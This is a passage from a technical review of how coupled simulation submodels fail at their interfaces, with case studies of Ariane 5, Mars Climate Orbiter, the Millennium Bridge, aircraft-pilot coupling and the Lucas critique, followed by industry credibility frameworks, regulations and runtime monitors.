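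A short calculation shows why. Let the mass and the stiffness of the spring both be 1, and let x be the position and v the speed. If both simulators hold their inputs constant for an interval H and otherwise make no error, the new values are

x′ = x + Hv and v′ = v − Hx

The energy is proportional to x² + v², which should stay constant. Instead,

x′² + v′² = (1 + H²)(x² + v²)

so every exchange adds energy, however short the interval. After 10 seconds the energy has grown as follows:

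| Exchange interval (seconds) | Number of exchanges | Final energy, with 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 1.3 |

A shorter interval only postpones the problem. In the earlier example of a tank that fills and drains in alternate steps, the error stayed small because draining reduces any excess, but the spring has no friction to reduce its error. According to *On meeting Energy Balance Errors in Cosimulations* (2017), errors in the exchanged force act on the weight like a false supply of power, and a method that corrects the energy balance does not remove the instability.

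The order of the exchange also matters. If the weight's simulator takes its step only after receiving the spring's new force, the swings in this example stay bounded for any interval below 2 seconds. *Dynamic Co-Simulation Methods for Combined Transmission-Distribution System* (2018) found that simulators of two parts of a power grid were more stable when run in turn than in parallel. Its results closely matched the true solution with a step of 0.1, but one of the methods came close to instability with a step of 0.75.

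If two simulators each calculate a position by adding up the same exchanged speed over time, their positions gradually diverge. *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (2025) shows that switching to a shorter interval between exchanges during a run can increase this discrepancy.

### What a range check would have caught

A range check on the interface variables would have caught some of these failures, but often only after the coupled run had begun to go wrong:

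| Failure | Result of a range check | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat fluxes near coasts | Fails, if the range excludes such fluxes | None needed |
| Storm network crashes the climate model | Fails once inputs leave the training range | Calculate which waves the network amplifies |
| Coupled climate drifts | Passes at first, may fail after years | Compare the fluxes from the separate tests |
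| Spring gains energy | Passes until the swings are too large | Analyse the exchange scheme |
| Sea level falls | Passes at first | Add up the fresh water entering and leaving the ocean |
| Heat flux over ice has the wrong direction | Passes | Compare it with the temperature difference |
| Five-day averages are misaligned | Passes | Compare how each team processed its data |
| Ice edge moves in the Nordic Seas | Passes | Coupled run |
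| El Niño is too regular or too weak | Passes | Long coupled run that measures variability |

Several of the failures that pass the checks involve a relation between variables that are each within range. The teams could have found these before coupling by stating the relation as an interface obligation, such as a requirement that fresh water balance. The ice-edge and El Niño errors, by contrast, arise from feedbacks that exist only when both parts run together. Measured gains might have warned of the ice-edge error, but the teams discovered both errors in coupled runs.

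Range checks can also reject a usable model. The ocean in ACE2-NEMO started about 1 kelvin warmer than in ACE2's training data for the same period. A strict check could have stopped a run that produced realistic averages for decades.

A coupled run is evidence only about the conditions it covers. Duncan and colleagues do not expect SamudrACE to work when carbon dioxide levels change, because they trained it on a simulation with constant levels. When Antonio and colleagues ran ACE2-NEMO with the historical rise in carbon dioxide from 1951, its air temperatures followed those of a conventional model until about 1980. After that, the simulated sea surface cooled while the real one warmed, so a coupled test of only the first 30 years would have missed the fault.

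## Recorded failures where devices, physics and people meet

Climate modellers can fix a coupling error and rerun the simulation. Engineers have also found such errors in a rocket, a spacecraft, a bridge and an aircraft. Inquiries and later research on these cases are detailed enough to establish what people knew about each part, which quantity went wrong at the interface, and whether a declared condition would have exposed the problem.

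### A reused navigation unit on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute after launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which sends measurements of the rocket's orientation and movement to the main computer. Its design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Engineers had tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5, but they had not tested it for the new rocket's trajectory.

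The fault was in software that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature the team had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. While running, the software converted a number that depends on horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

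The software shut the unit down in response to the overflow. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and air pressure tore the tilted rocket apart. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the designers had planned for random hardware faults, against which a second unit is a sensible protection. Like the two sensors in fog, the two units failed from a shared cause.

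The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal-velocity variable on Ariane 4. But the source code did not record the reasoning, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The specification included neither the unit's velocity limit nor the rocket's velocity.

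The Board concluded that a declaration of the unit's operating limits would have exposed the mismatch, and wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Whoever wrote this one would have had to convert a limit on an internal number into a limit on the rocket's velocity while the alignment software was running. Pacti does the same kind of conversion when it eliminates internal variables from a contract.

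A test of the whole system could also have found the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. It considered the units fully qualified on their own, and it also had technical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, simulations with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

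### A declared unit that nobody checked

Mars Climate Orbiter was lost on 23 September 1999 because software on the ground did not follow a documented interface requirement. During the nine-month flight, small thrusters fired periodically to slow the spacecraft's flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. The ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigation team. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

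A range check might well have passed these numbers, because an impulse 4.45 times too small can still be plausible for a small thruster. A file format that included the unit with each number would have let a program detect the error. The team could also have compared two estimates of the same quantity, because the spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. However, NASA's investigators found that the navigators did not know this until long after launch.

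The error mattered more because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Sunlight pushed on the spacecraft's single, off-centre solar array and made the flywheels speed up. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The Doppler measurements showed only movement along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to that line.

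After the last course correction, the team expected the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars. Over the next week, the team lowered its estimate to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival to as low as 110 km. The orbiter had to pass at least 80 km above the planet to survive. A later calculation with the correct units put the actual height at 57 km.

The navigators noticed in April, within a week of receiving the first usable files, that the data were anomalous, but they tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it formally. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared one.

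This case is only weak evidence about separately verified parts, because NASA's investigators found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software end to end, and it was unclear whether anyone had independently verified it. It does show that declaring an interface condition is useless if nobody enforces it. A proof system that required an interface obligation for this file would at least have made somebody show that the units matched.

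### Walkers on the Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it at once, it swayed so far sideways that some had to hold on to the railings. Video showed a sideways amplitude of about 50 mm in the southern span and 75 mm in the centre span. The bridge closed after two days. Its vertical movements were as the designers had predicted, and its natural frequencies were similar to those of other footbridges.

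Walkers push sideways with only about a tenth of the force they exert vertically. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that before 2000, engineers assumed the sideways forces of people walking out of step would largely cancel, so they paid little attention to sideways vibration. This assumption was mistaken because people walk differently when the ground moves. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) reported in *The London Millennium Footbridge* that the sideways force depends on the deck's movement.

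In tests with crowds, engineers at Arup, which designed the London Millennium Bridge's structure, found that the average sideways force per walker is proportional to the deck's sideways velocity (*Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Ingenia). The walkers therefore act as "negative dampers", because they add energy to the swaying while ordinary damping removes it. When they add more energy than the bridge's damping removes, the swaying grows until people can no longer walk normally.

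Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give a formula for the number of walkers at which this happens:

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

Here f is the frequency of the sideways motion in cycles per second, M is the moving mass in kilograms, and c is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent the deck from swinging. The constant k is the force per walker for each metre per second of deck velocity, which Low and Burnton take as 300 newtons. The factor μ accounts for where people stand, because people near the ends of a span have less effect. It is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a typical span.

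For example, a span with a moving mass of 100,000 kg, a frequency of 1 Hz and damping of 1 per cent becomes unstable with about 84 walkers. With damping of 20 per cent, the limit rises to about 1,680.

This limit is the small-gain condition. At its natural frequency, the deck moves at a velocity equal to the force on it divided by 4πcfM, and the walkers return a force equal to Nμk times that velocity. The product of these two gains, Nμk/(4πcfM), reaches 1 at the critical number of walkers.

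A test below that number may give little warning. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test in which Arup gradually added walkers to the northern span. The sideways acceleration rose only slightly until there were 166 walkers, then grew so suddenly that the test had to stop. A successful trial with 150 people would have been poor evidence of how the span would behave at its full capacity of perhaps 700.

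Declaring a validity condition might not have exposed the problem either. Suppose the model of the walkers had been declared valid only when the deck hardly moves. The designers would have used that model to predict the deck's movement, found that it was small, and concluded that the condition held. To detect the instability, they would have had to assume a small movement and calculate whether the walkers' response made it larger.

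Similar incidents had happened before. A crowd of 300 to 400 made a German footbridge sway in 1972, and demonstrators did the same to the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, in 1975. But according to the engineers' article in Ingenia, few of these cases had been widely published, and practising bridge engineers did not know about the phenomenon.

### Did walking in step cause the swaying?

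Arup's engineers thought that the Millennium Bridge first moved slightly because some people's steps matched by chance. In their account, people then found it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their forces combined and the movement grew. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) models this process mathematically. Another such model, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, closely matches the full-scale tests on the bridge.

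Four days after the Millennium Bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson disputed the explanation that it wobbled because people walked in step. He compared the walkers to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance make it rock more. In 2008 John Macdonald of the University of Bristol also challenged that explanation, as the Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) reported.

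Belykh and colleagues explain how people can drive the deck's sideways motion without walking in step. Two walkers whose steps mirror each other push the deck equally hard in opposite directions, so their sideways forces cancel. If the deck moves left during the step, the angles of their legs change, and the walker pushing left pushes harder sideways while the other pushes less hard. This leaves a net force in the direction the deck is already moving.

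Belykh and colleagues simulated three models of walkers on a bridge, adding people one at a time. In one model the walkers could not change the timing of their steps, yet the bridge became unstable. In another they had a strong tendency to fall into step, but did so only after the swaying had begun to grow. An earlier study of that model kept the number of people constant during each run and supported, with some caveats, the explanation that walkers falling into step make the bridge unstable. The conclusion may therefore depend on how the simulated crowd builds up.

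Observations on other bridges also suggest that a bridge can sway without people walking in step. On Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, a crowd caused two sideways motions at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency. Video from Japan's Toda Park Bridge suggested that at most 20 per cent of the crowd walked in step. However, sensors worn by people on another Japanese bridge showed that the wearers matched the bridge's frequency. For many other bridges, Belykh and colleagues list "no evidence" of walking in step, which may only mean that nobody measured it.

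The best-known test of the Millennium Bridge cannot settle whether walking in step started the swaying, because Arup told its walkers to match the northern span's frequency. A correct prediction of the critical number of walkers cannot settle it either. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) also predicts this number well, at about 165, but its analysis suggests that walking in step may be an oversimplified explanation of how the motion began. The evidence now favours the view that walking in step usually follows from the swaying and can then strengthen it. But *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributes the bridge's movement to walkers locking into step with it.

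The two explanations imply different validity regions for a bridge design. People normally sway from side to side about once per second. If a bridge became unstable only when walkers matched its sway, a bridge that swayed only 0.4 times per second would be safe, since few people would slow their steps that much. Belykh and colleagues warn that a designer who relied on this reasoning could leave out dampers that the bridge needs.

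The results of their own model depend on how walkers keep their balance. In one simulated case, walkers reduce the swaying if they place their feet according to their speed relative to the moving deck, but increase it if they use their speed relative to the fixed ground. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality give some support to the second strategy, but people in a real crowd may use either.

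Arup could repair the bridge without settling the dispute because it had measured the walkers' total effect. It installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned masses that absorb vibration. About 2,000 people walked across the bridge in a test in January 2002. Newland reports that accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

### Pilots and aircraft that oscillate together

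An aircraft that is stable when nobody touches the controls can oscillate violently when a competent pilot flies it. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) calls such events aircraft-pilot coupling. The Council concluded that deficiencies in the aircraft's design cause most of the severe events, although the older term, "pilot-induced oscillation", suggests that the pilot is to blame.

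On 26 January 1960, a small oscillation developed between an early T-38 training jet and its stability augmentation system, which automatically moves the control surfaces to keep the flight steady. The pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the system off and tried to steady the aircraft himself. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was pitching up and down with accelerations of up to 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) in each direction. The oscillation continued at 1.2 cycles per second and gradually grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. It stopped when the pilot let go of the controls.

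Control engineers explain such events by treating the pilot as part of a feedback loop. In a simple version of the crossover model, associated with Duane McRuer, the pilot sees a deviation x from the desired attitude and corrects it after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −K x(t − τ)

The constant K combines how strongly the pilot moves the stick with how strongly the aircraft responds. The deviation dies away if Kτ is below π/2 (about 1.57). Above that value, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing.

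With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit for K is about 7.9 per second, and the oscillation at that limit has a frequency of 1.25 cycles per second. This is close to the T-38's frequency, but the agreement doesn't test the model because it depends on the chosen delay. The equation also leaves out the aircraft's bobweight, a weight in the control linkage that changes the force on the stick as the aircraft accelerates. The National Research Council lists the bobweight and the primary control system as factors in the incident.

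The equation shows how two acceptable parts can fail together. If a pilot produces K = 5 with a delay of 0.2 seconds, Kτ is 1 and deviations die away. If a new control system adds another 0.2 seconds, Kτ rises to 2 and the same pilot behaviour makes deviations grow. Deviations can also grow in the original aircraft if an alarming event makes the pilot react more strongly, raising K from 5 to 8 and Kτ to 1.6.

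An engineer could declare a limit on Kτ and measure the aircraft's share of the delay. The pilot's share of K is harder to specify because it changes with the task. The National Research Council notes that sustained oscillations require a pilot who reacts strongly and continuously, and that few flying tasks demand this. Severe events usually follow something unexpected, such as a gust or a sudden change in how the aircraft responds. Tests of pilots in routine flight would therefore miss the conditions that usually lead to severe events.

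Replacing a mechanical interface with an electronic one can also remove information. The motors that move an aircraft's control surfaces have a maximum speed. With some older hydraulic controls, the stick resisted further movement when a motor reached this speed. With electronic "fly-by-wire" controls, the pilot feels no resistance and may keep commanding a response that the aircraft cannot give. Industry had no reliable way to rule out these problems in 1997, when the National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* reported that the requirements for developing new aircraft neither prevented them nor ensured that people would recognise them.

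### People who respond to a new policy

Walkers and pilots react to movement that they can feel. People also react to what they expect, so estimates of their behaviour under one policy can mislead anyone who uses them to choose another. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economic models describe people's decisions, which depend partly on how they expect taxes, prices or interest rates to develop. A change of policy alters these expectations, and therefore the relationships that economists measured under the old policy.

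For example, suppose households spread any gain in income evenly over the future, and that the interest rate r is 5 per cent a year. The government changes taxes from time to time, and a fraction ρ of each change remains after every year. When a household receives a tax cut of x, it raises its yearly spending by

x · r / (1 + r − ρ)

The response depends strongly on how long people expect the tax cut to last:

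| Share of the tax cut that remains after each year | Extra yearly spending from a cut of 100 euros |
|---|---|
| 0 (a single payment) | 4.8 euros |
| 0.5 | 9.1 euros |
| 0.9 | 33.3 euros |
| 1 (a permanent cut) | 100 euros |

Suppose an economist measures household spending in a period when every tax change shrinks by half each year, and finds that households spend 9.1 per cent of a tax cut. The government wants each household to spend 10 euros more per year, which by the economist's model takes a cut of 110 euros. If the government makes this cut permanent and people believe it will last, each household spends 110 euros more per year, 11 times the intended amount.

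A range check would pass if tax cuts of 110 euros were common in the data, even though the government's rule for setting taxes had changed. The economist could have declared that the estimate applies only while tax changes halve every year. But then the model could not be used to evaluate a policy with a different pattern, which is often the reason for building it.

The same difficulty affects a world model that includes people. A team may build a submodel of household electricity use from measurements taken under fixed prices, then couple it to a controller that changes prices every hour. Households may learn the controller's pattern and charge their cars just before an expected increase, making the submodel inaccurate even though it was accurate when the team tested it.

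Economists disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and reported in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995) that they had found virtually no evidence that the critique applied to actual economic data. Jesper Lindé responded in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) by applying the usual statistical test to simulated economies in which a policy change did alter people's behaviour. He found that the test often missed the effect in samples of realistic length.

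American monetary policy had changed over several decades, yet simple statistical models of the economy often appeared stable. Glenn Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005) offers another explanation for this. It shows that plausible models in which people look ahead would predict such stability, because past policy changes were too small to alter the measured relationships much. This is reassuring about modest policy changes, but we can infer little from it about a controller unlike any that people have experienced.

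Lucas's critique also suggests modelling the parts of behaviour that policy does not change. In the example, the interest rate and the habit of spreading income over time stay the same. An economist who knows them can calculate the response to any new value of ρ. Many economists therefore build models from "deep" parameters, such as people's patience and preferences, and use them to calculate how decisions change with policy.

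This works only if the deep parameters are stable and the theory that uses them is correct. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez allowed such parameters to vary over time in a model of the American economy. Those that describe how firms set prices changed along with inflation, so they were not independent of conditions. The spending rule in the example also has limits. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles studied the American tax rebates of 2001 and found that households spent 20 to 40 per cent of the money on non-durable goods within the three-month period in which it arrived. People who spread income evenly would have adjusted their spending when they learned of the tax cut, rather than when the cheque arrived.

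### Causes and frequency

The cases can be sorted by the three causes of shrinkage:

| Cause | Cases | What could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An input violates the receiving part's conditions | Ariane 5 | A declared velocity limit, compared with the trajectory |
| | Mars Climate Orbiter | Enforcing the declared unit |
| Errors grow through the coupling | Aircraft-pilot coupling | Limits on delay and on how strongly the pilot reacts |
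| The model omits an interaction | Millennium Bridge | Making the walkers' force depend on the deck's movement |
| | Lucas critique | Declaring the policy under which people were observed |

Some failures had more than one cause. The Millennium Bridge is also an example of growth through feedback once the model includes the walkers' response. The orbiter's unit error mattered because its effects accumulated over months.

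These cases cannot show how often coupling invalidates an assembled model, because people investigated them after something went wrong. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that swayed under crowds, but do not say how many similar bridges carried crowds without swaying. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully handle thousands of problems. Those successes rarely become case studies. The National Research Council describes severe aircraft-pilot events as rare, although most pilots have experienced mild ones.

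The table cannot show which cause is most common either, because an overflow leaves a clear record in a computer's memory, while an omitted interaction may go unrecognised for decades, as it did on footbridges. To estimate how common each cause is, researchers would have to choose a set of assembled systems before knowing how they performed, then record whether each coupling worked or failed.

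## What industry checks in an assembled model

Companies have written procedures for deciding in advance whether to trust a simulation. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) reviewed such procedures to see whether they work for assembled models, and found no adequate method for judging an assembly from what is known about its parts. The team comes from the French research institute IRT SystemX, the carmakers Renault and Stellantis, and two other companies.

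### Frameworks designed for single models

The review covers five frameworks for assessing a model's credibility, which means how much confidence a user can place in it for a given purpose:

| Framework | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B | Traceable data, verification, validation and technical review, repeated after every modification |
| Predictive Capability Maturity Model | A maturity level for each aspect of the model, such as its geometry, physics, code and uncertainty |
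| Prostep ivip white paper | Charts of the model's strengths and weaknesses |
| IRT SystemX questionnaire | A minimum score in each of five areas |
| EU regulation on automated driving | Evidence about the team, the data and the validation of virtual tests |

According to Barbedienne and colleagues, all five assess standalone models, and none has a systematic way to handle composition. The minimum scores in the IRT SystemX questionnaire depend partly on whether a model will join an assembly, but the questionnaire still scores one model at a time.

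The frameworks are hard to extend to assemblies because most validation methods compare a model with measurements. Early in a car's design there is no car to measure, and a supplier may be unable to share its test data. To protect their know-how, suppliers also often deliver compiled models, which the carmaker can run without seeing the equations. The carmaker then has to estimate a submodel's gain from test runs instead of calculating it. The frameworks also rely largely on what model builders report about their own work, which customers have few ways to check.

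The review examines published frameworks, not everyday engineering practice, and a careful team may test its couplings even if no framework requires it. But researchers in other fields see a similar gap. In *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues (2023) called for tools that check whether models fit together in meaning and purpose as well as in syntax.

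### Measuring how much each submodel matters

Barbedienne and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each submodel affects the outputs that a decision depends on. For example, if engineers use a simulation to decide whether a car's brakes are adequate, and the cabin-heating submodel hardly affects the stopping distance, they can concentrate on validating submodels that affect it more, such as the tyre submodel.

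The simplest method is to change one parameter slightly, record the effect on the output, and repeat this for every other parameter. The results hold only near the chosen starting point. In the heated house, the pump runs well below full power when it is 10 °C outdoors, so lowering its maximum output by 1 per cent has no effect. At −1 °C the pump runs at full power, and the same change cools the house by about 0.2 °C.

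The Morris method makes small changes to one parameter at a time, starting from many random points. It ranks parameters by influence but gives only a rough indication of how they interact. Sobol indices measure interactions by dividing the variation in the output among the parameters and their combinations. They require independent parameters and a single number as output, such as the longest stopping distance. If the simulator is slow, an engineer can fit a fast statistical approximation, called a surrogate, and analyse that instead.

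Two statistical methods need only one run. Granger causality tests whether the past values of one variable help to predict another, and lasso regression selects the variables that best predict an output. Both test for straight-line relations, so they can miss a curved one. For example, a building's energy use may rise on both cold and hot days, and a straight line could then show no dependence on the outdoor temperature.

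AI researchers use ablation studies, removing neurons from a network to find out which ones matter. Barbedienne and colleagues think ablation fits the problem best because it tests whole components. However, removing a submodel leaves the next one without an input, so they suggest substituting a simplified or degraded version of the removed submodel. Nobody has yet developed this into an established method.

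The table compares the costs for an assembly with 50 parameters, assuming 10 starting points for the Morris method and 1,000 samples for Sobol indices:

| Method | Simulation runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility frameworks | Depends on the validation plan | Necessary, but do not cover composition |
| Small changes around one point | 51 to 100 | Fast, but valid only near that point |
| Morris method | 510 | A useful first filter |
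| Sobol indices | About 52,000 | The most rigorous, but expensive |
| Surrogate | Enough to fit it | Suits slow simulators, but loses accuracy with many parameters |
| Granger causality and lasso | 1 | The cheapest, but can miss curved relations |
| Ablation | At least one per submodel | Addresses the right question, but not yet usable |

At one minute per run, the Sobol indices would take 36 days.

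Apart from ablation, the methods that use simulation runs measure the influence of parameters or individual variables. It is unclear how to judge a whole submodel from such results, for example when one of its 20 parameters matters a lot and the others do not matter. Replacing whole submodels would avoid this problem, but replacing them one at a time can miss joint effects, as in the earlier lane-change example.

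The analysis by Barbedienne and colleagues also requires each submodel's inputs to stay strictly inside its validity region, since the results mean little otherwise. But whether the inputs stay inside is part of what an engineer wants to find out. In the heated house, a 10 per cent loss of pump output on a cold evening takes the indoor temperature below the occupant model's limit. An engineer cannot use such a run to measure influence, but it shows that a modest error in the pump model can make the assembly invalid. A program that discarded the run without a warning would hide this.

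These methods measure influence inside the simulation, which can differ from influence in reality. The model used to design the Millennium Bridge did not include how walkers respond to sideways movement, so no analysis of it could have shown that this response mattered.

### Matching submodels to test cases

Companies that test automated cars in simulation may have many thousands of test cases, too many for experts to choose the submodels for each one by hand. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed having a program do part of this work. It would match the submodels' contracts with a contract for each test case, which states the conditions of the scenario and the accuracy needed to trust the result.

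The program first checks that connected submodels use the same data types and physical units, which is the check that the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software lacked. It then composes the submodels' contracts and tests whether the result refines the contract of the test case. Refinement means that the assembly accepts at least the conditions of the scenario and guarantees at least the required accuracy:

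A_test ⊆ A_assembly and G_assembly ⊆ G_test

For example, suppose a car brakes from 60 km/h on a dry road in a test case, and the library has two models of the car's motion. One needs less computation but is valid only up to 50 km/h, while the other is more detailed and valid up to 130 km/h. The program rejects an assembly with the first model, because that model's assumption excludes the scenario, and then tries the detailed one. If several assemblies pass, the program can choose the one that needs the least computation. If none passes, the quotient operation gives the requirements for a new submodel.

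People still have to write all the contracts, translate each scenario into the variables the contracts use, and decide how accurate a test must be. Braun and colleagues leave this last question open, but one option they consider is requiring a result that is unambiguous despite the error. Suppose a car passes if it stops at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and the simulated distance can be wrong by 0.5 metres. A result of 3 metres is a clear pass, but with 2.3 metres the real car might stop only 1.8 metres away. The accuracy a test needs therefore depends on its result, which nobody knows when choosing the submodels.

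The proposal also assumes that analysing the submodels' regions is enough to predict how the assembly behaves, and that the connections pass values unchanged and without delay. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption always holds. They had not yet tested the method on realistic models, so there is no evidence of how many bad assemblies it would reject or how much work the contracts would take.

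### What official rules require

The EU's regulation on automated driving covers more of the assembly than Barbedienne and colleagues suggest. The March 2026 version on EUR-Lex requires a manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in its input data, its parameters and the structure of its models. The manufacturer must then propagate all these uncertainties through the simulation toolchain as a whole and add safety margins where necessary. This resembles Petty's advice to propagate error ranges through a composite.

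The regulation is less strict about what the manufacturer has to validate. It allows validation of "one or more" of four things: separate subsystem models, the vehicle with its environment, the sensors with their environment, and the integrated system. Validating only the subsystem models could therefore be enough. The authority that approves the vehicle may physically test the complete integrated tool, but does not have to. The regulation does not specifically require anyone to check whether interface variables fall within the validity region of the submodel that receives them.

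One provision requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a validity region, because tests inside the scope cannot establish how the toolchain performs outside it without further assumptions about its errors there.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, is more cautious in its guidance on the regulation. It considers validation alone insufficient for credibility, partly because validation has a limited scope and real-world data are hard to obtain. Each release of a toolchain should come with a document describing its intended use, assumptions and domain of validation. The guidance also includes a scale, taken from NASA, that separately scores how much a toolchain and its use have changed since the previous release. This distinction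 would have helped with Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory with a nearly unchanged navigation unit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for self-parking cars, which manufacturers will be able to sell in larger numbers, but left the credibility rules for simulation unchanged. Its provision allowing manufacturers to use "clear interfaces" in their arrangements with suppliers concerns managing safety across organisations, not the coupling of models.

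A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires credible testing, including validated virtual test environments. Under a parallel UN text, the draft global technical regulation, authorities would judge whether a manufacturer's simulations are suitable and could demand audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This amounts to a declared validity region for the whole assembly, though the summary mentions no method for deriving it from the submodels.

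The draft sets no level of detail or accuracy for simulations, according to London in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. He explains that accuracy depends on how each user configures a simulator, which makes a single threshold hard to set. This is plausible, though London works for a company that sells simulation software and so has an interest in stricter rules. Regulators are also considering common rules for virtual tests of all kinds of vehicle equipment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still have to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the treatment of components, among other things.

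### Monitors that compare a system with its model

Checks before use cannot cover every condition a system will meet, so engineers also check models while they are running. Braun and colleagues propose generating monitors from their contracts. Such a monitor checks simulated values against each submodel's assumption and guarantee, and reports which variable violated them and when. It can detect when an interface variable leaves its declared region, but if it receives only simulated values, it cannot detect that the simulation differs from reality.

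That requires measurements of the real system. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method that derives monitors from a model with a safety proof, and proves that the monitors are correct. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, its controller acts at least every 10 seconds, and x is the current volume in litres. The model allows an inflow, in litres per second, of at most

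(100 − x)/10

and never more than 1. It predicts the next volume by adding the inflow multiplied by the elapsed time.

A monitor that only checked whether the tank held more than 100 litres would raise the alarm after the overflow had begun. ModelPlex derives monitors that act earlier:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. At 95 litres the limit is 0.5 litres per second, so the monitor rejects a command of 1 litre per second, which could bring the tank to 105 litres before the controller acts again.
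- The model monitor compares successive measurements. If the tank held 90 litres and received 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds, it should now hold 95. A reading of 97 triggers an alarm even though the tank is not full.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real inflow can exceed the command by 0.2 litres per second, the monitor permits a command of only 0.3 litres per second at 95 litres.

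The model monitor can detect an influence that nobody modelled, such as rain falling into the tank. A range check would miss this because 97 litres is an ordinary volume. The monitor has to tolerate small differences because no model is exact.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a system starts in a safe state and its measured behaviour satisfies the monitor, the model's safety proof applies to that run of the real system. However, the result covers only the moments measured so far. Guarantees about the time between measurements, or about the next step, require someone to supply a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, just as someone had to choose the 85 per cent for the heat pump.

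### Switching submodels during use

A system can also respond to changed conditions by switching submodels, as the lane-changing car does in the 2023 experience report by Biglari and Denil. When no indicator blinks, the car uses two simpler models. One includes acceleration, and the other, which needs less computation, leaves it out. The model without acceleration misplaces a car by half its acceleration multiplied by the time squared. For a prediction three seconds ahead and a tolerance of 1 metre, that model is valid only for accelerations up to about 0.22 metres per second squared.

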